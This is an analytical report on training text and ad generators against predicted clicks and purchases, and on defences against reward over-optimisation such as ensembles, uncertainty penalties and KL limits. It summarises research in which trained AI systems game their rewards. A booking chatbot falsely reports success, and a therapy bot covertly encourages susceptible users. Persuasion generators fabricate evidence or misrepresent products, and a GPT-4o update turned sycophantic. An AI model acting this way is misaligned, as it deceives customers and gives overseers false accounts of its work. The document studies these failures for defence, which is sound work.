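Tencent uses a recommender of this kind to choose ads in Weixin Channels, the short-video feed in its messaging app. In *GPR*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) train it in a simulator that uses copies of the company's production predictors of click-through and conversion rates, along with recent snapshots of the serving system. For each user request, the generator proposes about 40 existing ads. The reward is the predicted revenue per thousand impressions, plus weighted terms for goals such as predicted clicks and conversions. For the final choice of ad, training compares each reward with the group average, much as GRPO does.

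The first live version used DPO on pairs the researchers ranked by predicted reward. It raised CTCVR by 3.16% and the value of goods sold by 2.11% over Tencent's older system, but it also had a new architecture, so the gains can't all be attributed to training on predictions. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the value of goods sold by another 0.70%. Zhang and colleagues warn that gains in simulated reward do not translate directly into revenue.

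The GPR paper reports no collapse. GPR chooses from ads that already exist, and the predictors have real data on many of them, which probably leaves less room for false predictions than free writing does. With the DPO version, CTCVR rose more for ads at most three days old (4.02%) than for older ones (2.78%), so a shortage of data on new ads did not cause obvious harm. But the paper gives no hit rate after reinforcement learning, and the overall gain could have hidden a mild loss of accuracy or variety.

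### False predictions and lost quality

The cases differ in whether anyone checked the predicted gain against what people did:

| Case | What got worse | Evidence on true outcomes | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdLlama, trained too long | Relevance and repetition | None for these ads | Lost quality, probably false predictions |
| RELATE with only structural and CTCVR rewards | Diversity and semantic quality | None for this version | Lost quality, probably false predictions |
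| Chatbot trained on predicted hearts | Helpfulness and repetition | 28% more hearts | Lost quality |
| JD.com recommender, GRPO alone | Hit rate and invalid codes | Fewer hidden items found | False predictions |
| Amazon beauty products | Variety | Hit rate almost unchanged | Lost variety |
| Amazon sports products | Variety and hit rate | Fewer hidden items found | False predictions and lost variety |

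Repetition is the most common symptom, but it doesn't show which of the two failures has occurred. The chatbot's repeated goodbyes came with a real increase in hearts, while JD.com's recommender lost accuracy as its predicted clicks rose. A company whose ads become repetitive therefore knows something is wrong with the text, but still has to run the ads to learn whether the predicted clicks are false.

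The strongest evidence of false predictions comes from recommenders, which choose from a fixed catalogue. Models that write ads can produce texts unlike anything in the log, so their predictors probably make larger errors. The most direct evidence from ads is that the top-scored text did poorly in the field test by Lee and colleagues, but that was a single text.

Baidu could test its own case with 10,000 impressions of each version's ads. If the version with only structural and CTCVR rewards really brought 450 conversions per 100,000 impressions instead of 128, the test would show about 45 conversions against 13, a gap of more than four standard deviations. Justifying the test would be harder, because customers would see ads that the company already believes to be less accurate and less compliant.

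## When real sales rise because the text misleads

A live test of Baidu's least restrained generator might show that its extra conversions were real. But if misleading claims produced them, some of the harm would come later, and even perfect predictions of conversions would not include it.

Suppose an honest ad brings 20 purchases per 100,000 impressions, and adding a false claim about the product raises this to 26. Buyers return 2 of the 20 and 9 of the 26. The seller makes $30 on each purchase that buyers keep and loses $15 on each return:

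| | Honest ad | Ad with false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 20 | 26 |
| Returns | 2 | 9 |
| Seller's profit | $510 | $375 |

A generator rewarded for CTCVR learns to write the second ad, because the reward includes only the first row of the table.

Rewarding purchases instead of clicks removes much of the incentive for clickbait, but not for false claims or invented urgency, which can also raise purchases. Invented urgency is harder to catch than false claims, because a fact-checker can compare "free shipping" with the seller's delivery terms but has nothing to check in "Hurry, you'll regret missing this." *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of AI agents trading with each other, classifies artificial urgency as manipulation and reserves "deception" for claims that are demonstrably false or self-contradictory.

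### Training on simulated shoppers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a generator to win customers makes it less honest. It used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products on Amazon, the generator wrote two sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 shoppers with short biographies, and each shopper had to buy from one of the two pitches.

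The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the generator to imitate the pitch that most shoppers chose. The second, text feedback, also teaches it to predict the shoppers' written thoughts about both pitches. Neither method uses a separate predictor. The same simulated shoppers train and test the generator, so any gain is real within the simulation, and prediction error can't explain the harm.

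GPT-4o checked the pitches for another 1,024 products:

| Generator | Choices won against the untrained version | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |

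The 57% rise is a change from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15. Chance alone would move the difference between two counts this small by about 5, and Qwen won almost no extra customers. The better evidence is that misrepresentation rose in all four runs, and again in all four when El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place. These eight results aren't fully independent, because pairs of them share a baseline, but training probably does make the pitches slightly less honest.

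The extra misrepresentation can't account for Llama's gains, though. With text feedback, GPT-4o flagged only about three more pitches than before. Even if those three had persuaded every shopper, they would have added less than 0.2 points to a gain of 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from better writing or from misleading claims that GPT-4o missed.

It may have missed quite a few. El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would likely count as unfair or deceptive, which is a roundabout way to find a false product detail. One trained pitch described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description never mentioned silicone. A claim-by-claim comparison would catch that kind of error more reliably. (On a sample of 20 sales pitches, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels 18 times, but a sample that small says little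 about rare errors.)

### The abstract and the tables

El and Zou's abstract combines results from two different training runs when it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Their tables show that rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3-point gain in sales, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which increased sales by 5.9 points.

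The election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Qwen gained 2.4 points in that run. In the Llama run that gained 4.9 points, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the combined figures understate the rise in disinformation for that run and overstate the rise in populist rhetoric.

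"Increase in sales" is also a loose description. The figure is how far the trained generator's share of choices exceeded 50% in a contest where every shopper had to buy something, so it can't show whether total sales would rise.

The social-media figures come from a single run. Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. "Disinformation" here means any number or quantity that is missing from the source article. For Llama, the same measure fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, while the posts became more popular. Disinformation in election speeches was unchanged on average when the audience consisted of demographic profiles. Training for an audience's approval therefore doesn't always make text less accurate; the effect depends on the model and on what the audience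 likes.

El and Zou also checked one result with real people, showing 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asking which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00016, which assumes that every choice was independent. But 19 people judged each pair and probably tended to agree, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies.

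The larger problem is that the human check tested persuasion but not deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would flag about one of the 49 pitches from the trained generator. People seem to have preferred that generator's writing in general, and we can't tell from this result whether its false claims misled them.

### Heavier training

The low rates of misrepresentation may partly reflect how little the training changed the generator. A generator that perfectly imitated the better of two texts would have a KL divergence of at most log 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats, from the original generator. Full reinforcement learning can do more damage, as it did at Bing when there was no phrase penalty.

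In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a closer follow-up with heavier training. Their generators, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger language model played a juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it didn't support. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

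The juror started out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, Qwen3-8B raised the juror's confidence by an average of 37 percentage points. After 100 steps of GRPO, the increase was 86 points, and fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication also increased on a task the generators had never trained on, in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, with Qwen3-8B's fabricated claims more than doubling. Generators trained against the stubborn juror fabricated evidence in almost all cases, compared with 73% for those trained against a more open-minded juror.

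Some of these fabrications were probably mistakes. When Wei and colleagues gave the generators fabricated claims alongside the real evidence, versions later in training were more likely than earlier ones to accept the same claims as true. A company therefore can't rely on a trained generator to check its own ads.

### Whether the false claims do the selling

If false claims don't help to sell, an advertiser could remove them and keep the extra sales. The best evidence for this comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. One condition used best-of-n selection, in which a predictor trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn.

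With two open models, using the predictor to choose replies moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, people found replies with more factual claims more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims made no clear difference after accounting for the total. The predictor had favoured replies with more claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong.

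The invented silicone could have arisen the same way. If a generator learns to mention a product's material because specific pitches sell, it has to make one up when the description doesn't name it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some further support. In its bidding contests between AI agents, allowing GPT-5 to deceive made it fabricate more, but it didn't win more often.

After adjusting for differences between cases and prompts, Wei and colleagues found that false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes, so the generators could earn a high reward without lying, but the reward did not favor honesty.

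Ads may resemble the trials more than the political conversations. A made-up statistic about immigration is one argument among many, but a false promise of free delivery lowers the price the buyer expects to pay, so claims like this probably do increase sales.

### Returns and regret

Advertisers have their own reasons to avoid misleading copy, and the largest field experiments with machine-written sales text found no sign of harm. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. In December 2023, the retailer showed AI-written product descriptions to half of 4.8 million shoppers. Sales rose by 2.1%, and the share of orders returned within a year fell by 3.9%. In a test of push notifications, the share of people who bought something rose by 3.0% and returns fell by 11.4%. Customer ratings didn't get worse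 in either test.

Nearly half of the retailer's own products previously had little or no description, so the AI often supplied information that buyers had lacked. That would explain why both sales and satisfaction improved. However, Fang and colleagues don't describe training the generator to maximize predicted clicks or purchases. Their results show that machine-written copy can increase sales without misleading people, but they don't show what happens when the generator is rewarded for sales.

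Fang and colleagues acknowledge that returns may also understate dissatisfaction, because sending a cheap item back across a border may not be worth the trouble. The average buyer in the description test spent less than $12.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured regret more directly. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. With immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value they got from their purchases fell. One assistant trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, when neither did.

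The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of assistant:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so a company that compared them then would have had no reason to suspect the first one.

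Luo and colleagues' refund model makes it possible to base the reward on purchases that buyers keep. This would account for some of this harm, but deception could still be profitable. In the example at the start of this section, the false ad earns less than the honest one because nine of its 26 buyers return the product. If fewer than six returned it, the false ad would earn more, and the seller would no longer have a financial reason to avoid it.

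Lost trust is harder still to include. Suppose misled customers become 10% less likely to click on any of the brand's later ads. The predicted click rates of all five texts in a GRPO group then fall by 10%, so their advantages don't change. A predictor trained on pairs also misses the loss, because the click rates of both ads in a pair fall equally. The advertiser loses money, but training doesn't penalize the misleading text that caused the loss. If people come to distrust online ads in general, other advertisers bear much of the cost.

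### A small susceptible minority

A misleading text can raise sales without fooling most people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through.

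In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

This made the harm hard to find. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, and it stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming success. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of their trips,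 for instance by questioning the weather at their destination.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic for people in general. They argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, since 2% was enough.

That reply is especially strong in advertising, where few people respond to anything. Suppose an email normally has a CTR of 3%, and 2% of recipients are so easily alarmed that half of them would click on a fake account warning. If everyone else clicks at the usual rate, the warning raises the CTR to 3.9%, a far larger gain than most honest rewording achieves. A generator that sees each customer's history could send the warning only to the people likely to fall for it. A reviewer who read 100 emails at random would then expect to find about two warnings.

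### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, although users had liked it in testing. The updated chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

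OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the case shows that a live test can miss a problem. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company followed the users' response and completed the release on April 25, 2025. By April 27 it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

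The ratings were real, as were the extra hearts in Meta's chatbot test, so predicting them more accurately would not have helped. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception even when live tests look good. An advertiser with the same rule would sometimes have to reject its best-selling ad.

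## Ensembles of predictors and penalties for uncertainty

A company can fit its predictor several times from different random starting points and compare the results. The predictors mostly agree on texts like those in the log, because plentiful data constrain their predictions there. On unfamiliar texts they extrapolate, often with different results. In the earlier example, where logged ads contained at most two urgent phrases, predictors that fit the log equally well might still predict different CTRs for an ad with six, such as 3.7% and 2.9%. An ensemble combines the scores of several predictors into one reward, and more conservative versions lower the reward where the predictors disagree.

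### Three rules for combining scores

If k predictors give a text the scores r₁ to rₖ, the usual rules are:

- **Mean:** reward = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- **Worst case:** reward = the smallest of r₁ to rₖ
- **Variance penalty:** reward = mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − mean)² and λ sets how much disagreement costs

Here are three texts scored by five predictors, with λ at 0.5:

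| Text | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.5, 1.0, 3.5, 0.8, 2.7 | 2.50 | 0.8 | 1.48 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.00 | 4.9 | 5.00 |

B ranks above A under the mean, because its scores of 4.5 and 3.5 outweigh its two low ones. A ranks higher under the other two rules. The variance of B's scores is 2.04, which lowers its penalized score by 1.02 points, while A loses almost nothing.

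Now suppose the true value of text C is only 1.0, and all five predictors overrate it for the same reason. Every rule picks C, and the variance penalty is close to zero because the predictors barely disagree.

When the scores come from click data, the size of a variance penalty depends on the unit used for CTR. If a CTR prediction of 3% has a standard deviation of one percentage point across the ensemble, the variance is 1 in squared percentage points but 0.0001 in squared fractions. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is half a percentage point in the first case and 0.005 percentage points in the second. A λ copied from another system may therefore have almost no effect.

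The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, can in effect ignore a predictor when the predictors are fitted to pairs, like AdLlama's. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so one predictor may happen to score every ad for a prompt 3 points higher than the others do. It would then almost never supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the fitting loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

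### Five predictors and noisy labels

Early evidence for ensembles was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with small open models. They trained five predictors on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, they also flipped 25% of the labels.

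The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single predictors. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation with either clean or noisy labels, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

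Under PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five predictors' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The generator trained on the mean was evidently moving towards texts like B, which a few predictors overrated.

Under PPO, the cautious rules stopped over-optimisation only when combined with a KL penalty, but a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of quality. A single predictor needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the generator so much that it lowered the final gold score. Four predictors worked about as well as five, but three were noticeably worse.

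Random label flips are an easy test for an ensemble, though, because they contain no pattern for all five predictors to learn. The mislabelled sudoku grids ending in 7 did contain a pattern, so training that classifier five times with new seeds would probably have produced five classifiers that accepted invalid grids ending in 7.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, producing 25 predictors per size.

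The 25 largest predictors, with 3 billion parameters each, had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 64 new summaries, two of these predictors scored the same one highest only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

Predictors that shared a pretraining run also shared more errors. When one predictor was used to select the best of 64 candidates, its average score for the selected text rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Scores from other predictors with the same pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from predictors with different pretraining rose 76% as much. A held-out predictor built on the same base model as the reward would therefore miss some of the reward's overestimate.

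The same difference appears in the quality of the chosen summaries. A larger reward model compared them with the generator's ordinary output:

| Reward used to choose the best of 64 | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One predictor | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues had done, brought less than half the improvement of varying the pretraining seed. The cautious rules didn't help here. Scoring by the worst case of the five separately pretrained predictors won 88.3% of comparisons, slightly less than scoring by their mean. With the smallest predictors the cautious rules did slightly better, so caution may help mainly when the individual predictors are poor. The two studies also likely differ because this one chose the best of 64 outputs, a much milder selection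 than Coste and colleagues' best of 12,500.

Reinforcement learning exposed the errors that no rule could catch. A chatbot trained on the mean score of five separately pretrained predictors wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid mistakes. The members of the ensemble had all learned to reward these features, so their scores resembled those for text C.

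The longer summaries are a case of extremal Goodhart. People in the data slightly preferred longer summaries, and every predictor extrapolated that preference too far. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. AdLlama's early tendency to write overlong ads looks like the same problem, and an ensemble might not have prevented it.

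Ensemble members from different companies can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator to solve maths problems and rewarded it with the average judgement of models from four families, including the generator itself. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the mean, so a more cautious rule for combining the judgements might have done better.

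### How much a correlated member adds

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) includes a formula that shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a larger ensemble. If every pair of members has errors with correlation η, then m members are worth

m / [1 + η(m − 1)]

independent ones. With η at 0.5, five members are worth 1.7, and no number of members is ever worth more than two.

In the earlier estimate for AdLlama, the predictor had a correlation of about 0.51 with true CTR, so using it to pick the best of 30 drafts would gain about 1.04 standard deviations. Averaging five such predictors with independent errors would raise the gain to about 1.63. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, five predictors would raise it to only 1.24, and an unlimited number would raise it to 1.31.

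The worst-case rule fails only when every predictor in the ensemble overrates the same draft. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a recent proof that pairwise correlations do not determine how often this happens. Suppose each of three predictors overrates 10% of drafts, and any two of them overrate 4% in common. If that 4% is the same for every pair, all three predictors overrate it and the rule fails on 4% of drafts. If each pair has its own separate 4%, no draft is overrated by all three and the rule never fails. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

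### One formula behind the three rules

The size of λ looks arbitrary so far. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the weight of the KL penalty, β. They imagine an adversary who can give more weight to the pessimistic predictors but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The reward under the adversary's best choice is

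−β × log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change the weights, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with

λ = 1/(2β)

When λ is 0.5, β is 1. Text B scores 1.69 with the exact formula and 1.48 with the variance penalty, so text A still ranks higher with both.

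The variance penalty and the exact formula can differ greatly when β is small. With β at 0.1, λ is 5, and the variance penalty gives text B a reward of −7.7, although no predictor scored it below 0.8. The exact formula gives 0.95. Deriving λ this way is therefore risky for a company that uses a weak KL penalty, because good texts could be rejected over modest disagreements between predictors.

Either version takes almost no extra computation once the ensemble exists, but five scores are too few to measure a variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% of the true variance. By the same formula, reducing it to 20% would take 51 predictors. Best-of-n can also exploit this noise by choosing texts to which the five predictors gave similar scores by chance.

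The paper is purely theoretical, so the gain from setting λ this way is unknown. It uses the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty only for simplicity, and a company could choose a different value for each.

Pair labels normally record which text won but not by how much. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the margin to make the predictor's confidence more reliable, and click counts supply that margin directly. If two ads get 62 and 60 clicks from 2,000 impressions each, the first is better with a probability of about 57%. If they get 62 and 20, the first is almost certainly better. Fitting the predictor to those probabilities would make it learn less from the first pair than from the second.

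### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Five full predictors need about five times the computation and memory of one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one language model with three output layers, each producing its own score. In a test at 1.3 billion parameters, using the lowest of the three scores worked about as well as using three full models. But the three outputs share everything below the last layer, so they probably share more errors than separately pretrained predictors do.

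*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses one predictor instead of an ensemble. The predictor estimates a range for each text's score, and GRPO takes that range into account. The ranges are set by a conformal method, which uses errors on known examples to choose a width that should contain the right score a given share of the time. This guarantee normally holds only when new texts resemble the known examples, and a generator's texts become less like them as it trains.

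#### A predictor with fewer features to exploit

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed how the predictor computes its score. An ordinary predictor turns a text into a long list of numbers and adds them up with positive or negative weights. Theirs describes the text by a set of factors and computes

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

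Each θ is the strength of a factor in this text, and each Φ is that factor's weight across all texts. None can be negative. The model represents uncertainty about each value with a probability distribution, and fitting pulls most of the values towards zero unless the data support larger ones. The weight for text length, for example, should fall towards zero if other factors explain people's choices better.

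The method adds a small network on top of the language model. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, it reached 74.2% held-out accuracy, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary predictor and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The evidence on generators is thinner. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the chatbot trained with the new predictor 51% of the time, with 18% ties. The other chatbot was trained without any predictor, so an ordinary predictor might have produced some of the same improvement. Duan and colleagues also report that best-of-n over-optimised against an ordinary predictor, while the new one continued to agree with a gold model.

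For click data, the method's benefit depends on the kind of error. It could discard a feature that predicts clicks only weakly, but it would be less likely to discard a confounded phrase such as "just landed", which does predict clicks in the log.

#### Checking the direction of each update

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily a small change to the predictor would reverse the sign of a draft's advantage, and with it the direction of GRPO's update. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only one predictor and computes, for each draft,

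radius = |advantage| / distance of the draft's features from the group average

The features are the numbers that the predictor's last layer combines into a score. Changing the weights of that layer affects a draft's advantage most when its features are unusual, so an unusual draft needs a larger advantage to be equally reliable. (The formula is exact for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.)

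The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a threshold. Suppose two drafts both have an advantage of 0.6, but the features of one are at a distance of 2 from the average and those of the other at 12. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the ordinary draft keeps an advantage of 0.4, while the unusual one drops to −0.6, so training makes it less likely. In some of the experiments, the threshold reversed the sign of the advantage for 40% of the drafts in each batch.

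The calculation adds almost no time, since the predictor has already computed the features. In the experiment with the largest gain, a 1-billion-parameter generator wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared them with human-written ones:

| Training method | Win rate at the end |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| Plain method | 21.0% |
| Three predictors with an uncertainty penalty | 6.1% |
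| SignCert-PO | 60.0% |

SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over the plain method overstates its advantage. The plain method reached 55.8% before it collapsed, and SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%, so stopping the plain method at the right time would have closed most of the gap. Knowing when to stop is hard without the true outcome, so a method that doesn't collapse would be valuable to an advertiser. But Ono and colleagues tuned every method's settings using the gold model, which an advertiser doesn't have.

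The gains were smaller with other generators, and there was no gain with one 1.5-billion-parameter model (66.0% against 66.9%). SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

The ensemble's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. Using larger members did not help, and the win rate was 5.9%. On a different dataset of general instructions, the same kind of ensemble beat the plain method by 38.3% to 26.9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Three members may be too few, but more generally, an ensemble's benefit probably depends heavily on the task and settings.

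Like an ensemble, SignCert-PO can miss an error that has strong support in the data. If thousands of logged examples make "free" look attractive in every kind of ad, a small change to the last layer may not reverse the sign, and in that case the method will treat the sign as reliable.

### Diversity that could help with clicks

None of these experiments trained on clicks or purchases, so their relevance to advertising is inferred. The shared errors are likely to be worse in advertising. Five predictors fitted to the same Facebook log would all learn from the same audiences, photographs and accidental taps, and five conventional CVR predictors would all lack data on people who did not click. Changing the random seeds would not fix this, so the ensemble members need to be trained on different data.

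Fitting predictors to **different markets or channels** could expose confounding. Suppose the fashion brand that writes "just landed" operates in only two of five countries. Predictors fitted to each country separately might add 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 to an ad's score for containing the phrase. The mean adds 0.2 and the worst case adds nothing. The variance is 0.06, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ at 0.5, still leaves 0.17. When members differ by design, the worst-case rule may be the better choice, although it will also reject phrases that really work in only some countries. A predictor fitted to randomised email tests could also expose errors caused by Facebook's choice of audience.

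Fitting predictors to data from **different periods** could expose seasonal effects and late purchases. In the mattress example, a predictor fitted to yesterday's clicks would score "Sale ends tonight" higher, while one fitted to a three-month-old log, with all purchases counted, would score "Try it for 100 nights" higher. The disagreement would be a sign of an error that five predictors fitted to the same period would share.

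An ensemble whose members predict **different outcomes** could expose clickbait. If a vague headline doubles clicks without adding purchases, a click-through rate (CTR) predictor will score it much higher, but a good CTCVR predictor, which estimates the probability that an impression leads to both a click and a purchase, will not. The company needs to put the scores on a common scale before combining them. Disagreement is a sign of uncertainty when all members predict the same outcome, but here both predictors may be right. Purchase data are so noisy that the CTCVR predictor may be the least reliable member, and under the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, its errors could cause good ads to be rejected.

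**Using different base models** is the easiest change because it needs no new logs. It could reduce errors from pretraining, such as a preference for one style of writing, but all the predictors would still learn the flaws in the log.

Dividing the data leaves each member with less to learn from, though the loss may be small for a large platform. Under the law proposed by Aouad and colleagues, fitting on a fifth of AdLlama's seven million pairs would lower the best achievable gain by about 5%, or 9% if only one text in a thousand were relevant to each prompt. An advertiser with 5,000 tested pairs would have only 1,000 per member, fewer than the predictors in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed to learn anything useful.

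Dividing the log among the ensemble's members doesn't help if it contains only human-written ads. All the members would have to extrapolate to the generator's style, possibly with errors in the same direction, until the company runs some machine-written ads and adds the results. The company could use the members' disagreement to decide which ads to run, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing language examples this way worked no better than choosing at random.

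Even an ideal ensemble guards only against prediction errors. If a false promise actually increases conversions, accurate predictors will all predict the increase, and the variance penalty will be close to zero.

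## Keeping the generator close to the logged data

An ensemble fails when all its predictors make the same mistake about an unfamiliar text. Another defence is to discourage the generator from writing unfamiliar texts. Methods differ in how they define familiar text and how strongly they discourage other text. Some use no predictor and train the generator directly on the logged clicks.

### What the KL penalty allows

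The usual training objective, expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. The best possible generator gives each text a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the predictor wrongly scores one odd text 5 points above all the others, and the reference model writes that text once in 10,000 times. With β at 1, the exponential multiplies the text's weight by e⁵, or about 148, and the text makes up about 1.5% of the output. With β at 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share is about 69%. A company that halves β to raise predicted scores a little could end up with a generator that writes the same odd ad most of the time.

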